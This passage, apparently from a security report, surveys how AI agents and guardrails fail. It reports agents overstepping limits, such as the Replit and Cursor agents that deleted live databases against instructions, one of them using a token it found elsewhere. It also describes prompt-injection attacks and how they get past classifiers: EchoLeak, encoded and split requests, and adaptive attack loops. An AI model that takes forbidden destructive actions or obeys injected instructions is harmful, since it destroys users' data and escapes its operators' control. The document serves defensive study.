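The same reasoning applies to private records. Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers questions about orders. Ana has logged in as customer 4071. Ben, customer 5112, lives on the same street.

In one version, the developer writes "show users only their own records" in the system prompt and gives the model a tool that searches all orders. Ana asks about the parcel for Mill Lane. The tool returns two orders, hers and Ben's, and both become part of the string that the model reads. The model has to work out which order belongs to Ana and leave out the other. It will probably do so, but it might confuse the two. If Ana wants to see Ben's order, she can also claim to be his wife, then a shop manager, then a technician, and try again whenever the model refuses.

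In the other version, the developer applies a permission filter when the application fetches the records. The model still chooses what to search for, but the query is:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ? AND street = ?`

The application's code fills the first placeholder with the customer number from Ana's login and the second with the model's search term. The model can't change the customer number, so the database returns only Ana's order. Ana may still get the model to ignore its instructions, but it has none of Ben's records to show her.

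*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the binary permissions of ordinary software, which either allow an action or don't, with the ambiguity of instructions in natural language. The filter's protection disappears, however, if the developer lets the model supply the customer number or reuses one customer's conversation for another. The filter also can't stop the model from misreading Ana's order, or from following instructions in a hostile email to send the order to a stranger, if the model has a tool that can do so. Those risks need other limits, such as rules that a program enforces on each tool call.

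### Prohibitions that agents broke on their own

The agent in Summer Yue's inbox broke a written rule with no attacker involved, and so did a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the Replit agent when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. It had been told explicitly not to proceed without human approval, Fortune (2025) reported. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

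To prevent a repeat, Replit changed how it set up databases rather than relying on a firmer instruction. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, according to NDTV. An agent that deletes the database it is working on then destroys only a test copy.

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported that the agent had run into a login problem, found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to make the deletion. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said that both Cursor's system prompt and his own project's rules had failed. He concluded that system prompts are "advisory,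 not enforcing".

HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes a rule that forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asks for them. That is narrower than the article suggests. The agent deleted the database through the cloud provider, so it broke the purpose of the rule more than its wording. A token without permission to delete databases would have stopped it regardless of how the rule was worded. The agent's "confession", which much of the coverage repeats, is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model generated it afterwards in answer to a question.

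To study such behaviour more systematically, Zhang and colleagues turned 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions into 286 tasks. In each task, the agent could do what the user wanted without overstepping, but nothing prevented it from going further. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request, than when they met a malicious instruction (23.5% against 17.6%). Because the tasks are based on cases in which agents had already overstepped, 19.2% is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use.

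### What system prompts are good for

Written rules do change behaviour, and even a sentence or two can make a large difference. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to touch. The agent never went beyond those limits when the prompt included the statement, but it did in 17.1% of cases when the statement was removed. The agent wasn't under attack, and the result doesn't show that such a statement would hold in a long, messy project.

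System prompts also suit rules about subject and tone. McCauley and colleagues found that models kept to the topics the system prompt allowed in 97.1% of tests, even when a user asked for something else, and obeyed bans on disparaging remarks in 96.4%. A shop can probably tolerate its AI assistant occasionally giving an opinion on football.

A developer can also use the system prompt to explain things that ordinary code can't express. A permission filter can stop Ana from seeing Ben's order, but a developer can't use it to tell the assistant to ask which parcel she means, to admit when it doesn't know, or to be patient with a customer whose order is late.

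## Why do guardrail classifiers miss attacks that the main model understands?

A guardrail classifier has a simpler job than the model it protects, but it is usually much smaller and trained on far fewer examples, so it can miss an attack that the main model understands.

### From labelled examples to a verdict

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, describe how they train a small classifier. They start with prompts that carry the label "safe" or "unsafe". Their classifier, a version of the language model GPT-2 with 137 million internal numbers, splits each prompt into tokens, processes them and outputs a probability for each label. The training program then calculates a loss, which measures how wrong the classifier was:

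loss = −log(probability given to the correct label)

If a training prompt is labelled unsafe, the loss is about 0.1 when the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives a probability of 0.1. The training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set. The classifier learns what counts as an attack mainly from these labelled examples.

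Ordinary code blocks a message when the classifier's score exceeds a set threshold. If the stranger's message to the email assistant scores 0.62, a threshold of 0.5 blocks it and a threshold of 0.7 lets it through.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested seven detectors of prompt injection, three of which they had trained themselves. To set the thresholds for those three, they tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 on examples that they had kept out of training. They chose the value with the highest F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks caught):

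F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When one of these classifiers was trained five times from different random starting points, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although F1 on the main test hardly changed. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean a 70% chance of an attack, and a threshold that suits one classifier may not suit another. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) compares detectors at thresholds that give a fixed, low false alarm rate, which is closer to the choice a developer with mostly harmless traffic has to make.

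Lowering a detector's threshold catches only some of the missed attacks. A detector from ProtectAI, a security company, caught 85.8% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's main test at its default threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.002 raised this to 91.3% but caused more false alarms. The attacks it still missed scored below 0.002, which means the detector rated them as almost certainly safe.

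### Same text, different training

Peter Garraghan, chief executive of Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, gives the usual explanation for such errors in Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*. He says that most guardrails are lightweight classifiers trained on selected datasets, while the models behind them have learned from far broader text. An attack can therefore succeed if it differs from the classifier's training examples but the main model still understands it.

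The classifier and the main model may not receive the same text. Before the classifier scores a message, other code cleans it and splits it into tokens. According to Garraghan, this step can merge or discard unusual characters, so the classifier scores only the harmless text that remains, while the main model still gets the full message.

Classifiers can also learn to recognize the dataset a prompt came from rather than the attack itself. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security vendor Zenity, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Some datasets contained only attacks and others only harmless text, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the dataset. One classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. In the usual test, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, Fomin's attack classifier scored 0.996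 out of 1 for separating attacks from harmless text across all thresholds. When he tested it on a dataset left out of training, the score fell to 0.912. Removing the shortcuts he had identified barely changed the result, so he doesn't claim that they cause the whole fall.

Fomin's study also tests the mismatch argument, though he doesn't emphasise this. If the only problem were that small filters understand less than the main model, using the main model as the filter should solve it. Fomin asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to judge whether prompts were attacks. With the best usable wording of the question, it caught 46.0% of indirect injections at a false alarm rate of 3.5%. He also trained a simple classifier on the same model's internal activity as it processed each prompt. At the same false alarm rate, this classifier caught 68.2% of indirect injections, even on datasets it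 had not seen. The model's internal activity therefore held information about attacks that its verdicts didn't reflect. But the classifier still missed almost a third of the attacks, so giving a filter the main model's reading of the text only partly solves the problem.

### Where the gaps appear

The simplest reason is that a classifier may not recognize an unsafe request when its form changes. Yang and colleagues took 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts and rewrote each in three ways that kept its meaning. LlamaGuard-8B, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, blocked 72% of the originals, but only 50% of the versions wrapped in a template, 20% of those embedded in program code and 12% of those in an encoded form. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the classifier learned mostly from unsafe requests in ordinary English. The test was small, and they were arguing for a guardrail of their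 own. The test also measured only what LlamaGuard blocked, so it doesn't show how many of the rewritten prompts would have produced a harmful answer.

A classifier is better at catching disguised attacks after training on similar ones. Shire and Kim trained their detectors on data that included attacks with altered characters, and the detectors caught more than 96% of 405 such attacks in the test. One of the detectors caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal and financial language, but only 43.5% of those phrased in the vocabulary of computer code, which were not disguised.

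Languages with little training data produce a similar gap. Wang and colleagues' comparison of guardrails included 315 jailbreak prompts in Bengali. The table gives some of their results for guardrails that check the input. The last column shows how often the main model, Llama 3 8B, gave a clearly harmful answer without a guardrail. Prompt Guard is the predecessor of the PromptGuard 2 classifier in LlamaFirewall. GuardReasoner is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

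| Attack | Passed Llama Guard | Passed Prompt Guard | Passed WildGuard | Passed GuardReasoner | Harmful answer with no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 jailbreaks collected online | 56.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| 100 requests broken into parts within a prompt | 84.0% | 94.0% | 50.0% | 36.0% | 10.0% |
| 315 prompts in Bengali | 95.2% | 100.0% | 79.7% | 34.9% | 4.4% |
| 600 attacks spread over several turns | 96.7% | 99.5% | 75.7% | 74.0% | 22.7% |

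Prompt Guard stopped every jailbreak in the first row and none of the Bengali prompts, so a single detection rate for it would be meaningless. The last column shows that this model seldom gave a harmful answer in Bengali even without protection, so most of the prompts that passed would have done no harm. A high pass rate is evidence of a weak filter, but it doesn't show that the main model understood and obeyed everything the filter missed.

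The second and fourth rows concern requests split into parts that can each look innocent, where the harm appears only when the main model puts them together. SelfDefend, another guardrail in the comparison, uses a language model to assess each prompt. It let through 59 of the 100 divided requests when it looked for harmful passages, but only 13 when it first summarised what the user wanted. Summarising gave no such advantage against attacks that extended over several turns, about three-quarters of which still passed.

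Some guardrails check the model's answer along with the user's request. At best, these reduced the rate of harmful answers to the multi-turn attacks from 22.7% to 10.7%. They did much worse against an attacking program that adapted each new message to the model's replies.

Shire and Kim's detectors score one string at a time and keep no record of earlier ones. If the email assistant scanned messages this way, it could pass two emails that are harmless separately but form an attack when joined in the string the model reads. Scanning the combined text would avoid this, but the longer text can create another gap.

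A small classifier can take in only a limited amount of text, while the main model may read a whole report. Shire and Kim trained one classifier on inputs of at most 256 tokens and another on at most 512, which is roughly 400 English words. If the application cuts off the text beyond the limit, the classifier never receives an instruction on the report's last page. A developer can instead divide the report into pieces and score each one, but this may split an attack between two pieces.

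In the remaining case, the filter can have the complete text but lack the context to judge it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same words can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. "Send me the latest profit forecast" is an ordinary message from a finance director but an attack from a stranger. More training on the text alone wouldn't help, because the words are identical. The filter would need information about who sent the message and what the agent can do. Fomin couldn't test PromptGuard 2 or LlamaGuard on attacks involving tool calls, because neither can accept a description of the agent's tools.

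### Scores on known and unseen prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports the largest fall in published scores. Young tested ten openly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. Each model's score was the share of prompts it classified correctly, by blocking harmful ones or allowing harmless ones.

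| Guardrail model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored highest on the public prompts, but its score fell the most on the new ones. Young suggests that its developers may have trained it on some of the public prompts, but says he can't prove this. The new prompts also differed in style. Many presented a request as academic research or company business, while the public ones tended to be openly harmful.

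The two columns are not directly comparable, because at least 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A model that allows nearly everything therefore scores much better on the public set. This accounts for most of LlamaGuard's fall, since Young's other figures imply that it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts, so its fall does reflect worse detection on the new ones.

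Some of the new prompts also have debatable labels. One of Young's "boundary cases" is a sensible safety question about which household chemicals people should never mix. By his labels, nearly all the errors on the ten boundary cases were harmful requests that the models wrongly allowed. The models together made errors 96.8% of the time on the 28 prompts with a business framing. One of these is a question about how a company detects slow damage to its machinery. Whether a guardrail should block it depends on who is asking, and the models didn't have that information. Young's results are good evidence that scores on public prompts can mislead, but 33.8% is a poor estimate of the share of new attacks Qwen3Guard would catch.

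### Attacks that take over the guardrail

An attack might give new instructions to a guardrail built on a language model, as Willison's did by including a message to the detector. This could be a worse problem than a missed attack. Wang and colleagues tested for it with 203 prompt injections from a public dataset. None made the guardrails abandon their task and produce some other text, though the guardrails were only modestly successful at recognising the injections.

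If none of the 203 injections succeeded, the true success rate for similar prompts is probably below about 1.5%. But the dataset was fixed, so the result provides little evidence about attackers who tune their text against a particular guardrail.

Young's results also limit how widely the finding applies. Two of the ten models he tested sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. In one example, Nemotron adopted the persona described in a jailbreak prompt. The percentages are approximate because Young identified these cases with an automatic search for long, conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand.

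He warns that this turns a guardrail into a source of harmful content, but that is true only if somebody sees the reply. Normally the application searches the guardrail's output for a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". If it finds no such word, the developer's code either blocks the prompt, which may be a false alarm, or lets it through, which is a miss.

### Whether newer guardrails have narrowed the gap

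The tests from 2026 don't show that the gap has closed. They use different attacks, so they can't measure a trend, but detection rates still differ widely between familiar and unfamiliar material. Shire and Kim found that PromptGuard 2 caught 36.9% of injections in their main test and Llama Guard 3 1B caught 42.0%, although its makers designed it to detect harmful content more generally. ProtectAI's detector caught 85.8%, but what appears to be the same detector caught only 8% of indirect injections in Fomin's test.

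Fomin saw similar swings in classifiers he built on newer models. One trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of a set of attacks on agents that was absent from its training data. One built the same way on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of them. A developer can't predict from a good average score how well a classifier will catch the attacks a particular application receives.

Some guardrails have made progress on specific gaps. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, GuardReasoner stopped about two-thirds of the Bengali prompts, while Llama Guard stopped fewer than one in twenty. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small model, based on Qwen3Guard, that also classifies records of an agent's actions and applies rules written for a particular customer. The extra training lowered its average score on eight standard tests by only 0.35 points. However, a version trained without a step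 to calibrate its confidence still made many errors on the newer tasks, scoring between 66 and 75 out of 100 on three tests.

Developers can also retrain a guardrail when a new attack appears. Yang and colleagues designed AdaptiveGuard to flag prompts that look unlike its training data and then learn from them. For half of the new attacks, it reached its best blocking rate within two updates, while LlamaGuard, retrained the same way, needed four. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a similar approach by a team with live traffic, which uses at least 30 examples of each new threat to start an update. Retraining can fix a known weakness quickly, but somebody has to notice the attack first.

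### A miss in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The EchoLeak flaw allowed a single email to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Reddy and Gujral, the email got past Microsoft's injection classifier because its text resembled ordinary business correspondence. Copilot still treated part of that text as instructions.

An outsider with no account at the company could have obtained confidential material from any email or file the employee could access. The employee would only have had to ask Copilot an ordinary question after the outsider's email arrived.

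The classifier was one of several defences that failed. Microsoft also used ordinary code to remove outside links from Copilot's answers and restrict which websites could supply images. The attack got around both because the code missed one type of link and a permitted Microsoft service could forward requests to other sites. Engineers could find and close those gaps in the code, but they could not find and close every gap in the classifier.

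Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so the only known data theft was in the researchers' demonstration.

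Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. These options keep a stranger's email out of the model's input whether or not the classifier recognises it as an attack, but they may also exclude useful messages from customers or suppliers.

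## How far does a guardrail's score hold up when attackers adapt and retry?

Testing a guardrail against a fixed list of old attacks shows only how well it stops those attacks. Schulhoff points out that such lists usually consist of prompts written to beat other models. A real attacker can look at the result, change the wording and try again, and may need to succeed only once.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) took 62 series of messages that had each beaten one of three leading models and replayed them word for word against all three. The series worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had beaten before, but in only 11.8% against the other two. A model can therefore score well on attacks developed against other models and still be vulnerable to attacks developed against it.

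### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried to break 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a major security conference. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the defences they broke was Google's own product, Model Armor. Schulhoff, who sells training in such attacks, helped run the part with human attackers.

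The defences belong to four families. Prompting defences add or rearrange text around the untrusted content, as the sandwich defence does. Training defences train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. Filters are guardrail classifiers. Secret-knowledge defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a different one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the untrusted content, and MELON raises an alarm.

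All the attackers, both programs and people, followed the same loop of proposing candidate attacks, scoring them against the defended system, and revising the best. One program used the target model's internal numbers to calculate which tokens to change. Another trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success. A third searched for attacks by having a language model rewrite the most promising candidates, with up to 800 tries per scenario.

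The table compares the success rates of fixed or weak attacks with those of automated adaptive attacks. Some values come from Willison's transcription of the paper's chart (*New prompt injection papers*, 2025).

| Defence | Family | Fixed or weak attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | 0% | 98% |
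| Circuit Breakers | Training | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 62% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

For Data Sentinel, the last figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task. For Model Armor, the chart shows 0% for fixed attacks, but the paper's detailed results give 28%.

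Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences, so readers can't use the table to rank them. It does show that a defence's success against fixed attacks predicted very little about its success against adaptive ones. PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the search program beat them in 71% and 89% of scenarios, respectively.

Some of the defences still helped. With no defence, the search program beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario and GPT-5 Mini in 75%. PIGuard reduced these figures to 71% and 49%, though the agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks. PromptGuard didn't change the figure for GPT-5 Mini. The search program received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a real attacker may not get. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence, since they block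 unsophisticated attacks. The researchers didn't test designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads outside text, because their attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios.

### The human contest

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in the human contest. They didn't know which defence they faced, if any, but they could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and the best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

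Most submissions failed, however. Of the six models protected by MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on each, by a stricter standard that also required the agent to finish the user's task. So a defence can stop nearly every attempt and still be beaten at least once in every scenario.

The success rate per submission is a poor measure of how well a defence works. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of attack submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter that only blocks text can't make an attack easier, so the difference probably reflects who was attacking and how often they resubmitted attacks that had worked.

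### More attempts, or better ones?

An attacker who keeps trying might succeed by chance or by learning how to get past the defence. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences against attacks adapted to each one, and the attacks beat every defence in more than half of the test cases. ProtectAI's detector caught 61% of the original attacks. After a program tuned the attacks against both the detector and the agent, the detector caught 1% on one agent and 10% on another.

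One comparison by Zhan and colleagues isolates the effect of adapting. It tests a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable, such as the gibberish that some attack programs produce. On one agent, attacks that a program had tuned without regard to the filter succeeded in 24% of cases, compared with 76% when the program took the filter into account. But the study used small, older models, tested each defence alone, and gave the attacker full access to the internals of both agent and defence. Few outsiders have that much access to a commercial system.

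Jain and colleagues tested newer models without such access. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another and themselves in 21 scenarios. In one, an author's reply to peer reviewers contained forged scores, and the attack succeeded if the target accepted the paper. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and saw the target's earlier replies, while the target started each round with no memory of earlier ones.

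In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0–1% of contests, depending on the target. By round 15, the success rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini. (An earlier abstract, with different scoring, gave a range of 8.3–19.0%.) Success rates were still rising when the test stopped, so the round-15 figures are not an upper limit.

Jain and colleagues then compared attackers that could see their earlier attempts with attackers that could not, giving both 15 attempts. Those that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. The sample is small and covers only three scenarios, but in those scenarios learning mattered far more than luck. The target models had no guardrail classifier in front of them, so the win rates don't measure how well a filtered application would resist these attacks.

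### The arithmetic of retries

Even without learning, retries add up. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a filter stops 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 14 times has about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95^14) of getting at least one attack past it. If the filter stops 99%, the chance passes 50% after 69 attempts. This is why Willison says that in application security "99% is a failing grade". An attack that passes the filter must still fool the model, so the chance of actual harm is lower.

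Published figures for whole models follow the formula only loosely. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The test came from Gray Swan, which sells red-teaming. With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, the formula gives 9.5%. Rounding could explain the gap, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% but give 5.8% after 100 attempts.

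VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. The formula would put the second figure at almost exactly 100%, and rounding can't explain the difference.

The formula overestimates the success rate when some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average success rate is 0.1%, as in the Opus 4.7 example. But after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the weak scenario, so attacks have succeeded in about 1% of scenarios rather than the 9.5% given by the formula.

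The formula underestimates the success rate when attackers learn. In Jain and colleagues' test, 0.3% of first-round attacks succeeded across all three targets. From that rate, the formula predicts 4.7% after 15 rounds, but the actual figure was 11.4%. The prediction is very uncertain because only three attacks succeeded in the first round, but their comparison of attackers with and without a record also supports learning as the explanation.

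Attempts with the same text are not independent. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. When Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address 24 times. Once an attacker has found wording that works, the average success rate of earlier attempts does little to predict whether the next one will succeed. The attacker can also use that wording on other people.

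### Newer models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times and beat every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. Participants could see the whole conversation, which made their task easier. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan reports a similar pattern from the company's contests, with a 100% success rate overall but only about one violation in every 25 chats.

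Scores on these attacks have improved since then. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reported that by autumn, attacks carried over from the Gray Swan contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved.

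The attacker consisted of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, it tried to make a model call a tool that had nothing to do with the user's request. The table shows how often it succeeded when its agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest of the attacker models tested.

| Model under attack | Scenarios beaten within 150 attempts | Scenarios beaten within 320 attempts |
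|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is clearly much harder to hijack than the other models, but attackers still hijacked it in a third of the scenarios. The unwanted tool calls were mostly harmless, such as recording somebody's blood pressure. A model might more often resist a request to steal data, because it could recognise the harm as well as the intrusion.

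Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the Gemini models' safety classifiers and other outside defences, so these figures don't measure guardrails. In a separate test, they left Google's defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with agents running on GLM-5.3. The agents succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, compared with 2 for an older adaptive attack. This rate is much lower than the table's, but the scenarios, the attacker and the number of attempts all differed.

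### Is it enough to slow attackers down?

Some defenders accept that attacks will occasionally succeed and try to make them more difficult. Google DeepMind (2025) says it aims to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex". SecurityWeek argues that this is the realistic purpose of security, and reports that one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

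The retry formula partly supports this view, because it depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If a company notices an attacker after five attempts, a filter that misses 5% of attacks has a 23% chance of missing at least one, compared with 51% after 14 attempts. Seeing earlier attempts can also help the target model. When Jain and colleagues let it see the previous rounds, attacks using the same instructions succeeded in 17 of 54 contests, down from 31.

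Detecting an attack can also protect later victims, though not the first ones. Willison, usually a critic of guardrails, likes OpenAI's plan to watch for new attacks across all its users and block them quickly, which should limit how long each attack works.

Schulhoff's contestants are evidence against this view because they kept going when guardrails slowed them down, though they had prizes to win and no punishment to fear. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard raised the typical number of attempts before a first success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46. The 33 extra attempts matter little to a program that can practise in private, but a stranger who has to send each one to a monitored mailbox risks getting caught every time.

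The argument therefore depends largely on where attackers can practise. An attacker targeting users of a popular assistant can often buy the same product and try out malicious emails on a private account, so the victim may receive only the version that works. Providers can make this harder by banning accounts. A company's own application is harder to copy because an outsider doesn't know its system prompt, tools or data.

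### How to read a perfect score

Suppose testers make ten attempts in each of 72 scenarios, and none of the 720 succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. A common way to set an upper limit is to find the rate at which a run of *n* failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the 720 attempts are independent, the limit is 3/720, or about 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario may be so similar that they provide little more information than one. If only the 72 scenarios can be treated as independent, the limit is 3/72, or about 4%. A report that gives only the number of attempts can therefore make the evidence look ten times stronger than it is.

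Scores from small samples are even less reliable. Jain and colleagues ran most combinations of scenario, attacker and target only five times. They calculate that zero successes in five contests is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%, and zero in 60 with a rate of up to 6%.

A score of zero can also come from how testers count. In one scenario, an assistant had to keep details of a supplier assessment confidential. The main scoring rule found no leaks in 45 contests. A broader rule, which searched the whole output for forbidden text, flagged 24 of them. Some of these may have been harmless repetitions of the attacker's own words, so the number of leaks depends on what the developer counts as one.

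Neither statistical limit covers new kinds of attack. Kurakin and colleagues' attacker, running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed to beat Gemini 4 Argon in any of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. The formula would put the upper limit at 3% for that attacker, but the same system running on a stronger model then succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios.

### What a useful test looks like

A test should measure whether attackers get the result they wanted from the whole application. For the email assistant, testers would send messages to a trial mailbox and check whether the profit forecast reached an outside address. Counting the messages the classifier flagged would miss attacks that got past it but then failed or were stopped by a later check. Results for the underlying model are no substitute either, because they can differ between environments. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in the coding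 environment that VentureBeat describes, but did not resist every attempt on the graphical interface.

Attackers in a test should know how the defences work and see the results of their attempts. Nasr and colleagues recommend using human attackers as well as automated ones, because automated attacks alone can't yet expose every weakness. They also advise researchers to try to break their own defences by hand. Testers should report the share of scenarios in which an attack has succeeded after one attempt, ten attempts and so on, rather than a single average.

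Someone also has to check the scoring. One of Nasr and colleagues' attack programs learned to earn a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence, so they verified the successful attacks by hand. An automated attacker can also be better suited to some targets than others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with an attacker that Gray Swan had trained against Claude models, and advises caution in comparing different models' scores.

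Developers need to repeat the test after every change to the model, prompt, tools or guardrails, because a change can replace one weakness with another. In repeat tests by Jain and colleagues, Opus 4.6 gave away another user's password in 30 of 60 contests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. But Gemini accepted forged authority in 26 of 60 contests, and Opus in none. A team that switched from Opus to Gemini to protect passwords would have become more vulnerable to forged authority.

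Automated attackers make such repetition easier. OpenAI trained one called GPT-Red and used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to attacks (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so testing with it alone could miss problems in those areas. Developers can also save every successful attack and rerun it after each change to check whether an old weakness has returned, but they still need new attacks to find other weaknesses.

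## What do false alarms and delay cost?

Developers also distrust guardrails because they block legitimate work. The checks take time and money too, even when they make no mistakes.

### A million requests a day

Suppose an application receives a million requests a day, and 100 of them are attacks. Its guardrail classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Each day it raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. At one minute per alarm, staff would need about 168 hours to review each day's alarms.

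If attacks make up 1% of requests instead, the same classifier raises 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so about half its alarms are real. The general formula is:

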